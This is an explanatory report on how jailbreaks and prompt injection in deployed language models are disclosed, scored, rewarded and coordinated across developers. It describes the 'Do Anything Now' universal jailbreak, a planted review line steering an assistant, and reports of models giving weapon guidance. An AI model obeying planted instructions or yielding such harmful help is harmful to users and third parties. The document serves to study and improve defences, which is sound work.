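# Security practice for deployed language models: vulnerability disclosure, automated detection and jailbreak response times

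## How software flaws are handled, and how a jailbreak differs

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer written requests. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. Developers usually add safeguards, which are measures to keep a deployed model from giving harmful help. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening its inputs and outputs with separate models called classifiers, and banning the accounts of people who misuse it. A jailbreak, which some writers call a "bypass", is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

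Developers increasingly handle jailbreaks the way software firms handle security flaws. Someone reports the jailbreak, and the developer rates its severity, looks for signs that it has been used and ships a fix. Anyone with the dates of these steps can calculate the response time. A jailbreak can also affect whether a model stays available. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how a disputed jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict access to the model in June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew it from all users.

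### From discovery to public advisory

A vulnerability is a security flaw in software. Vulnerabilities are usually handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the person who finds the flaw reports it privately and the maker gets time to fix it before the flaw is made public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since it opened in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

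In *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC divides the process into phases. A researcher discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor, the firm that makes or maintains the product. The vendor's analysts then triage the report by checking that the flaw is real and deciding how soon to deal with it, since a development team rarely has time to handle every report immediately. Engineers prepare and test a remedy, ideally a patch to the code. The vendor and the researcher publish an advisory describing the flaw and what to do about it, and the deployers, everyone who runs the product, install the patch. If a vendor does not reply, or one flaw affects several vendors, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

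The period of secrecy between report and publication is called the embargo, and researchers and vendors fought over its length for years. Publishing at once tells attackers about a flaw that nobody can fix yet. Waiting as long as the vendor likes removes the pressure to fix it, and meanwhile a second researcher may find the same flaw or one of the parties may leak it. CERT/CC (2000) set a fixed limit, announcing that from October of that year it would publish every report after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that default, but allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw and later publication if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC staff concede that 45 days is tough for a large organisation. They also observe that researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they must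 go public to make the vendor act.

The customary deadline today is 90 days, and its best-known user is Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used products. Under the team's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to make a patch available, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch so that users have time to install it. If the vendor releases a patch on day 47, for example, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor has asked for a grace period and can deliver within another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

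Vendors do not always fix flaws before the deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists fix times as of November 3, 2026. The maintainers of FreeType, a library for drawing fonts, closed three reports within a day, while Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took 101 days to close one. Six reports had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's Android and Pixel products.

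Software vendors invite reports of flaws through disclosure programmes, which are standing channels that offer no payment, and bug bounties, which pay for reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) apply the same distinction to AI. Professional Security magazine reports that they use the terms "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes" and "safeguard bypass bounty programmes".

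### Names and scores

Two public systems let people discuss the same software flaw without confusion. The first, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), dates from 1999 and gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. Matt Hartman of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says the agency has sponsored CVE for decades. CISA runs it with the non-profit MITRE and a board. Licensed organisations, many of them vendors, assign most of the identifiers.

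Speakers at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) stressed that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but not whether it should be fixed first. This distinction has become more important because AI tools now produce vulnerability reports in bulk. Participants complained that analysts must sort real findings from duplicates, false alarms and fabricated reports.

The second system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), ranks flaws by giving each a score from 0 to 10. It belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams. In the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), scores up to 3.9 are low, those from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, and those above that are high or critical. The base part of the score, as INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0* explains, reflects qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and for every user, and other parts adjust for circumstances.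 According to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), FIRST has insisted since 2019 that CVSS measures severity and that people should not use it alone to assess risk.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Suppose a bookshop has trained the assistant on its website never to give away the ending of a novel. If a customer finds a wording that makes it reveal who the murderer is, that wording is a jailbreak. The jailbreak is narrow if it works for only one detective story, and universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests, such as those for the endings of all the other novels and the staff's home addresses. CNAS describes a real universal jailbreak from the early days of ChatGPT, a block of text known as "Do Anything Now". Users could attach it to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content, and get an answer.

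Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the victim is usually the person using the model. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and these make it act against its user or operator. Say the customer asks the same assistant to summarise the reviews of a cookery book, and the book's author has planted a line in one review telling any AI that reads it to recommend the book warmly. The assistant does so, and the customer doesn't know about the planted line.

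Existing practice for handling software flaws works fairly well for prompt injection. CIRCL, the computer incident response centre of Luxembourg, reproduces the record of one such flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. An attacker could extract the contents of a private discussion. A researcher reported the flaw through a bug bounty, and it received a CVE record and a CVSS score of 6.4 (medium). The record lists the affected versions of GitLab, so a reader running version 17.6.4 knows to move to 17.6.5. Specialists have also catalogued the underlying mistake, which is that the application gives the model trusted and untrusted instructions without telling them apart. The catalogue entry, also on CIRCL's site, includes a warning that jailbreaking may have a different root cause.

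Jailbreaks fit this process much less well, first because it is unclear whether they count as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. When a model explains something it should have refused to explain, no customer's data is leaked, no file is corrupted and the model keeps running. But the definition also covers any behaviour that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a developer's rule against helping with cyberattacks might well count as one. The rules also forbid assigners from rejecting a case merely because it involves AI.

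The wording could therefore cover jailbreaks, but the organizations that assign identifiers have mostly not applied it to them. OpenAI can assign identifiers to flaws in its own products, but it excludes jailbreaks from its policy and sends reporters to other channels (OpenAI, 2025). NVIDIA argues that identifiers should usually not be assigned to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses them. A working group reporting to the CVE Board took a similar position. As a result, two researchers who find the same jailbreak will usually have no shared public identifier to show them that their findings match.

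### What changes with a language model

When GitLab fixed its flaw, it could name the first version without it. A jailbroken model has no equivalent line of code to correct. The model learned an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse by training on examples, and, as CNAS puts it, no model generalises perfectly. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a remedy may involve retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose.

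How much this difference matters is disputed. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because it says fixing them takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a developer may quickly block a known family of prompts while its learned defences remain imperfect against others. Private reports are still useful then, but developers should expect to make further repairs.

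A jailbreak may also work only some of the time, whereas a software exploit generally either works on a given version or does not. Cattell and colleagues point out that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, one missed message is hardly worth reporting, and even thousands may call for no more than routine retraining, but an easy way to get past the filter is worth reporting. Developers cannot accept some other outputs even once.

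Jailbreaks that work only some of the time are hard to triage. If a jailbreak works one time in twenty and each attempt is independent, an analyst who tries it five times has a 77 percent chance of seeing only refusals, and may close the report as false. An attacker who tries it a hundred times will almost certainly get through. A useful jailbreak report therefore needs a success rate and a number of attempts, while a software report might need only a single demonstration.

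The theft of a hospital's records hurts patients regardless of what else is on the internet, but the harm from a jailbreak depends on how much its output adds to what the person could already have learned. An explanation found in any library adds next to nothing, while a missing step in a weapon design could add a great deal. CNAS therefore proposes judging jailbreaks partly by what they unlock, from capabilities already available to severe ones otherwise out of reach. Making that judgement takes knowledge of chemistry or hacking more than knowledge of the product, and CVSS has no measure for it. The NCSC and AISI, in advice summarised by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, list how to judge severity as an open research question, especially when nobody knows the setting in which the model will run. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak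 Severity scale, published in July 2026, is one attempt to answer it.

A single jailbreak technique may also work on several developers' models. A software flaw can likewise affect several products, usually because they contain the same code, and the CVE rules then give them one shared identifier. But the same prompt can work on rival language models that share no code an outsider could name, so a researcher has no list of affected models and must test them one by one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple, public techniques yielded tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Much of the material for building jailbreaks is therefore public, though this result does not establish that any single jailbreak worked on both models. A developer who fixes one model without disclosing the flaw may leave others vulnerable.

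Lastly, a stricter safeguard against jailbreaks often blocks harmless requests, because a chemistry student and a poisoner ask some of the same questions. CNAS cites the release of Fable 5, for which Anthropic tuned the safeguards to be cautious and accepted that they would sometimes block benign requests. It can therefore be reasonable to leave a minor jailbreak unfixed for a while if the fix would turn away many legitimate users. Software vendors seldom have this reason to delay, because a good patch for a memory error removes nothing that an honest user wanted.

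### Hosted models and released weights

Defenders can often deploy a fix for a jailbreak more easily than one for a conventional software flaw. Most commercial models run on the developer's machines, and customers reach them over the internet, so the developer can change a model, or the classifiers around it, for all users at once. A patch for conventional software protects nobody until people install it, which is why Project Zero waits its extra 30 days. In most rows of its table, the date on which the first user's device was protected is "Unknown".

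Users of a hosted model generally cannot see which version they are using. Cattell and colleagues observe that once the developer fixes a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the developer's account of when a flaw appeared and when it was fixed.

This advantage disappears with open-weight models. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download, and cannot recall the copies. People also keep running old versions of ordinary software, but they are usually the ones at risk from its flaws, so they have good reason to update. Someone who wants harmful help from a model has good reason to keep the old copy, and can train it further to weaken the safeguards. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering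 dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but not necessarily durable against such further training. This result may not carry over unchanged to language models.

Project Zero's table records a single interval, from report to fix, but for jailbreaks it helps to distinguish three. Time to detect runs from the first use of a jailbreak until the developer learns of it. Time to mitigate runs from then until a measure stops the jailbreak working. The exposure window is the whole time that a jailbreak works on a deployed model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model, as Project Zero does for each report. Readers could learn a good deal about the developer of a hosted model from that figure. If a model's weights have been released, the exposure window may never end for copies already downloaded.

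## Who may report a jailbreak, and on what terms

A developer cannot fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and it often relies on people outside the company to find jailbreaks. Whether those people report what they find depends a good deal on the terms the developer offers, and many companies that sell AI products offer none.

### What 264 vendors accept

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the reporting rules of 264 companies, taken from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and search engines. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36 percent). About 40 percent ran bug bounties, 16 percent had disclosure programmes without payment, and the remaining 21 companies offered only a dedicated email address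 or similar channel.

The 36 percent figure is a poor guide to the companies behind the best-known chatbots. Only 8 percent of model providers had no channel, compared with 68 percent of firms selling data science and machine learning platforms. Many of those firms' products are harder for outsiders to reach.

A company that accepts security reports may still refuse reports of jailbreaks. Of the 264 companies in the study, 168 had some kind of policy, and 48 of those (18 percent of all 264) mentioned AI flaws. Only 11 addressed jailbreaks, of which three accepted reports of them and eight refused. The study's figure of 27 percent is three out of 11, and with so few companies, it would have been 36 percent if one more had accepted them. About 1 percent of all 264 companies expressly accepted jailbreak reports.

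The same companies were much more willing to accept other AI flaws. Ten of the 14 that addressed prompt injection accepted it, and all nine that addressed unauthorised access to data did. Piao and colleagues observe that companies accept an AI flaw most readily when they can describe it as a breach of ordinary security, such as one customer seeing another's data, but a jailbreak rarely fits that description.

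Companies whose policies mentioned AI were also more likely to make some commitment on response times (about 65 percent, against 31 percent of those whose policies did not mention it). These commitments ranged from a fixed limit of 90 days to a promise to reply as soon as possible. Of all 264 companies, including those with no policy, at most about a quarter made any such commitment. Someone reporting a jailbreak can rely on one even less often, because a company may promise a quick reply to security reports but exclude jailbreaks.

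Companies whose policies do not mention AI may still accept such reports. Cursor, which makes a code editor, patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two platforms that run bounties for other companies, have added AI categories to their submission forms, so a researcher can file a report without knowing whether the company will count it. Policies are also changing quickly. At least twenty companies revised their rules on AI flaws in 2024. Piao and colleagues stopped collecting data in August 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published the terms described below.

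### The programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The offer was open to experienced security researchers who applied and were chosen. Anthropic had also signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, which included a pledge to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

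By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had standing bounties for jailbreaks that elicit help with biological weapons. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was turning a bounty for one model, GPT-5.5, into an ongoing private programme and doubling the top reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the terms of its biological bounty as of March. In July, after the government intervened over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the HackerOne programme's terms as of early August.

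| | OpenAI, biological | Anthropic, biological | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| What counts | Universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement | No agreement to sign |
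| Publication | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Promised reply time | None in the announcement | None in the published terms | None in the announcement |

The two biological bounties test for universality in slightly different ways. The April version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered the full reward to the first person who managed all five, and reserved the right to pay less for partial success. Anthropic sends accepted testers its own set of harmful questions and pays more the more detailed and accurate the answers are. It also gives testers free access to a copy of its latest model with the live safeguards around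 it.

Harmful requests are harder to separate from legitimate ones in Anthropic's cyber programme, because security professionals break into systems every day with the owners' permission, whereas a biologist seldom needs step-by-step help with a weapon. So Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cyber safeguards should and should not stop. They should block requests to write ransomware, build a working exploit or find flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but let people debug their code and study malware. Persuading the model to fix a bug is therefore not a jailbreak. Neither is getting it to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, which Anthropic publishes anyway.

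Sources disagree on whether the cyber programme pays researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it uncompensated. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, describes it as a bug bounty and HackerOne as the platform where researchers report flaws and receive rewards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account is probably more reliable, because the post gives no amounts and seems to describe HackerOne in general.

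Anthropic also has less formal routes. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes a public form that anyone can use to send the company a universal jailbreak for biological threats. Other jailbreaks can be emailed to a separate address, listed in the May 2026 policy for Anthropic's ordinary security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. In that policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but it is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks sent to the separate address.

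At Anthropic, a researcher whom the bounties turn away, or who will not sign, can still use the form or the email address to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This weakens one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints, that such a researcher has nowhere safe to report it. But the page that introduces the form contains no commitment to reply, to pay or to let the researcher publish.

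OpenAI's other programmes are less open to jailbreak reports. OpenAI also runs a Safety Bug Bounty and a Security Bug Bounty, and refers people to both if they want to help with more than biology. However, El lado del mal noted in July that the ChatGPT bounty still did not accept jailbreaks, and the biological programme is the only OpenAI route for reporting them that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

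### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes as of August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The programmes cover conventional security problems, such as stolen company data or access to another user's account.

One reason Google gives, which Piao and colleagues found in its policy, is that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who carries it out. This is persuasive when a user gets a chatbot to swear at them, but much less so when the chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, because the people at risk are not in the chat. Google's other objections are that it expects fixes to take long-term work and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible".

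That second reason is a fair argument against paying for every jailbreak, because a company might spend a lot on small variations of the same trick. But it is a weak argument against accepting reports, because a company can use them to block the worst cases without paying for them. OpenAI once argued that flaws in models suit bounties poorly because it cannot fix them directly, but it now offers $50,000 for one kind of jailbreak, which suggests that a bounty can work if its target is narrow enough.

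Google prefers people to report bad answers through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to explain how the jailbreak works, which an engineer would most need to know. After a thumbs-down, Google might suppress one dangerous answer while the same method went on producing others.

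xAI's bounty rules directed people to report model problems to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. By his account, he received only an automated reply. This is a single report, and xAI may have read it and fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to find out and so could not judge whether it was safe to warn anyone else.

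Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. If a company acknowledges a report and someone later uses the jailbreak to hurt people, the victims' lawyers can show that the company knew about it. Legal scholars raised this concern in 2024. The explanation is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that it applies to xAI, and having too few staff to read reports would produce the same result.

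### Non-disclosure agreements and private grading

The biological bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic pay testers and have staff to receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to their secrecy. OpenAI's April agreement covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Anthropic forbids testers to reveal any jailbreak without its express consent, even one it has already fixed. Testers may say that the programme exists and that they took part. Anthropic may indefinitely store, share and publish whatever they submit.

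These agreements, unlike the embargo on a software flaw, set no date after which a tester may publish. A tester who refuses to sign might post the jailbreak on social media, where anyone can copy it before the developer has a fix. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why researchers would accept such a condition, particularly when they may not get paid. After OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, some users of the forum Hacker News raised similar objections, and one who worked in the field thought the agreement was a lot to ask.

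The developers have a serious reason for secrecy. A working prompt is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and the answers it produced may be dangerous for much longer. If a model has explained how to overcome a difficult step in making a pathogen, that explanation is still unsafe to publish after the prompt is blocked. The test questions could also show an attacker which steps experts consider important. The customary deadlines for disclosing software flaws cannot simply carry over to jailbreaks, because a software patch usually removes most of the danger in publishing and blocking a prompt may not.

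This does not justify keeping everything secret forever. A researcher could report that a universal jailbreak existed, which model it affected and how long the developer took to fix it, without revealing the prompt or the model's answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division: agreements could keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also inform governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness. Developers could accept these terms with little loss of safety, although they might receive less favorable publicity.

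Anthropic has very different rules for different flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its information systems, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company. People who sign the biological agreement can't be sure they are allowed to do that, while the cyber programme explicitly permits it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic to show a credible process for cyber jailbreaks after the dispute over Fable 5. Pressure probably played a part, but the two fields also differ. Security researchers have published flaws for decades and expect to do so, while biologists have no comparable custom of publishing instructions for making weapons.

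The contrast is sharper when Anthropic reports a flaw to another vendor. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) shortens the time vendors have before Anthropic publishes from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that the change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, and generally not to those that outsiders report to Anthropic. Project Zero will also shorten its 90-day deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

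Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that AI has made fixes faster and made a second party more likely to find the same flaw. The second point seems to apply to jailbreaks too. If researchers can build universal jailbreaks from simple public techniques, as Gleave's own work suggests, then silencing one researcher does less to keep the method from others. It still keeps the public from learning how well the safeguards held up.

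Even the more open programmes give the developer some control over when researchers can publish. In its security bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, which it has no deadline to give. The policy has no default waiting period, like CERT/CC's 45 days, for cases where the two sides cannot agree.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to how developers grade submissions. Anthropic uses an internal rubric for its biological bounty and decides at its sole discretion what deserves payment. Its judges may be fair, but the company has an interest in the result, since it would rather say that its model withstood testing than that someone broke it. A tester who disagrees with the grade cannot check it against the rubric, and the non-disclosure agreement prevents them from asking an outside expert in public. Gleave's organisation,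 FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has better access than most. He says that developers still dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetable for updating safeguards.

A fully public rubric for biology could reveal which details make an answer useful to a weapon-maker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for enough detail that a specialist could judge whether a submission qualifies, and ideally an appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. The appeal could work even if part of the rubric stayed confidential, as long as the expert could see all of it. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade submissions.

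They also point out that Anthropic itself has warned that, without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market. Higher rewards help prevent this, but they do less for a researcher who mainly wants to publish, and for whom $35,000 may not make up for permanent silence.

### What a developer needs before it invites reports

A developer can also open a programme too early. In *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post on how far software practice carries over, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute broadly favour programmes for reporting bypasses. But they warn that a developer must first have mature security management and a working process for responsible disclosure. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that without these, the developer might not handle the bypasses properly.

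Suppose a small company opens a reporting form and receives 400 submissions within a week. Most are duplicates or show only rude outputs, but one is a universal jailbreak. If nobody has the time to reproduce the submissions or the authority to change the safeguards, the form has not made the company any safer. The company may even be less safe if its inbox, which now holds a working jailbreak, is easier to break into than the model. The NCSC and AISI warn that sorting and managing reports could add significant overheads, and stress that having a programme does not by itself make a model safe.

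According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of their advice for the programme, the developer should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launch. This saves it from paying outsiders to discover what its own staff could have found. It should also define the scope clearly, so that participants know what would count as success. OpenAI's five questions do this rather well, since a tester can see whether the model has answered them but would have to guess what counts as "unsafe".

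Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce. The agencies suggest giving each report a unique identifier and providing tools to copy and share the material. A jailbreak may depend on the exact wording of several messages, which is hard to recall from memory, and the model may refuse on the next attempt even if the wording is the same. With an identifier, the tester and the developer can be sure they are discussing the same conversation. Google's thumbs-down falls well short of this because it gives the user no acknowledgement and no way to follow the report.

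The agencies leave open what incentives participants need and how public the programmes should be. Anthropic's biological and cyber programmes differ most on these two points. The agencies' experience comes partly from AISI's work evaluating safeguards and helping to judge a public competition, the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge. A competition has a closing date and agreed rules, but a standing programme must deal with whatever arrives, so its costs could be harder to predict.

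### Safe harbour

To find a jailbreak, a researcher has to ask a model for things its developer forbids, which may look exactly like misuse to the developer. The developer could close the researcher's account, cutting them off from unrelated work and preventing them from checking whether a later fix holds. It could also sue for breach of its terms. Some vendors name particular laws in their disclosure policies, including the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorised access to computers. A cautious researcher may wonder whether a jailbreak could fall under that act.

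A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe-harbour clause in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of those that did not. The 67 percent figure is encouraging, but it covers security research in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the protection may not clearly apply to jailbreaks if the developer has excluded them from the programme. Eight of the 11 companies that addressed jailbreaks had excluded them.

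Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 gives researchers uncertain protection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research if, in its sole determination, the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Among other things, researchers must not access other people's accounts, go further than they need to prove the flaw, or demand payment as a condition of reporting it. The promise covers only legal action and does not mention account bans, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose access.

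It is also unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks. The policy excludes them from the bounty but asks people to report them by email, with enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce the problem. A researcher who did so could reasonably argue that they had followed the policy, but might not want to rely on that argument in court.

Members of the biological bounty have the clearest permission to test, because Anthropic gives them a separate version of the model and authorises them to attack it. They must also open their account with an email address issued through HackerOne, which should make it easier to tell them apart from real attackers. But they have agreed not to publish, so an independent researcher who wants to remain free to publish has less certain protection, at least for biological jailbreaks.

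A better safe harbour would name jailbreaks explicitly and protect testers from action against their accounts as well as from lawsuits. It would not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or another developer from objecting to the same test on its model. The developer would also need to keep the power to act against people who falsely claim to be researchers. Requiring testers to identify their accounts in advance would help with this, but it would not protect someone who finds a jailbreak by accident and wants to report it afterwards.

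## Passing one report to every developer affected

When a jailbreak works on models from four companies, all four need to know, but the person who found it usually tells only one. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute says that people who find a problem in one model aren't checking all the other vendors for it. Anyone who does check then has to fill in a separate form for each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

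*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A company has little commercial reason to help a rival look safer, and the confidentiality agreements in some bounty programmes leave it unclear whether researchers may warn the rival themselves.

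### Two early proposals

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a process called coordinated flaw disclosure. They defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer would state both in an extended model card, a document describing the model's purpose and known limits. Someone reporting a flaw would submit example inputs and outputs and argue that they contradicted the card. The developer would check the examples and accept or reject the report, and the reporter could appeal a rejection to an independent panel.

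The panel would be most useful when the two sides disagree about numbers. Suppose a researcher says that a jailbreak works one time in ten, and the developer replies that the researcher picked lucky examples and the true rate is one in ten thousand. The developer may have data that would settle the matter but not want to publish it. The panel could examine the data in confidence and decide. Cattell and colleagues also wanted the examples kept and rerun periodically, because a flaw fixed in one version of a model can return in the next.

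One weakness of the proposal is that the developer writes the card. One of the paper's sample scope statements puts prompt injection out of scope because the model has no protections. That is fair warning for a bare model that other firms will build on, but a developer could also use a scope statement to exclude jailbreaks, as several already do in their bounty rules. The process also involved only one reporter and one developer, so it did little for the other three companies.

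A 2025 proposal with 34 authors addressed that problem. Its main ideas, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, were a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone concerned. Because many products contain another company's model without the public knowing, the Center would have to reach app developers and the sites that host models as well as the model's developer. It would also decide how long a sensitive flaw stayed secret and handle requests for more time. For flaws in a model's answers, the form would include a measure of how often the bad answers appeared, which would make a jailbreak that works only some of the time much easier to triage.

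### What the FLARE-AI survey found

The Center does not exist, but on July 1, 2026, some of the same researchers released the form as FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free, open-source website. They had first compared 12 existing reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

Longpre and colleagues identified five recurring problems in the 12 systems:

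- Reporters had trouble finding the right channel, and many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.
- The systems accepted different kinds of flaw and classified them in incompatible ways.
- Some forms were very long and others left out details that engineers need. The shortest had seven fields and the longest 53.
- Organisations rarely passed reports on in a form that others could use.
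- Few gave guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, so a lack of procedures does not fully explain why competitors don't share reports. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. CERT/CC and Google were the only two to ask on their forms about the reporter's plans to publish or whether the flaw was already public. The organisations that receive reports said they needed this information to decide what was urgent.

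Among the experts, researchers who find flaws wanted a new form to be short, while the people who would have to reproduce the flaws wanted detail. The FLARE-AI team compromised by requiring about six answers and offering up to 30 fields, most of which appear only when relevant.

### A FLARE-AI report step by step

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets four companies' chatbots to write ransomware. The reporting form has eight steps. The first has three yes-or-no questions, including whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site refuses the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could be a crime.

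The other two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers sort reports into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. Nobody has used this prompt yet, but a criminal could, so it would count as a vulnerability. If a gang had already used it against a hospital, it would be a security incident, and the researcher would see different questions.

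The researcher then names the affected systems and may leave contact details. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that a name such as "Claude" is not enough, because people can use Claude in several versions and modes, on Anthropic's website or inside other companies' products. An engineer who tests a different setup from the one the researcher used may see the model refuse and conclude that the report is mistaken.

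The researcher next lists the kinds of harm the flaw could cause and describes the flaw. The harm categories originally came last, but the team moved them forward to help people write the description. The researcher can also add instructions for reproducing the jailbreak, rate its severity for individuals and for society separately, and say when they intend to publish. The site suggests company policies that the behaviour may violate, based on the products the researcher selected.

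In the last step, the researcher downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The site preselects developers, coordinators and databases based on the researcher's answers, so naming four chatbots should select all four companies. The researcher can change the selection or send the report to nobody, and the site keeps no central copy. The file follows a standard format that the recipients' software can read, so they do not have to enter the details by hand.

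The form saves the researcher a lot of typing, but it doesn't show which models are vulnerable. The prompt may also work on a fifth chatbot that the researcher never tried, and someone would have to test that chatbot to find out. CERT/CC is one organisation that might do this.

### What happens at CERT/CC

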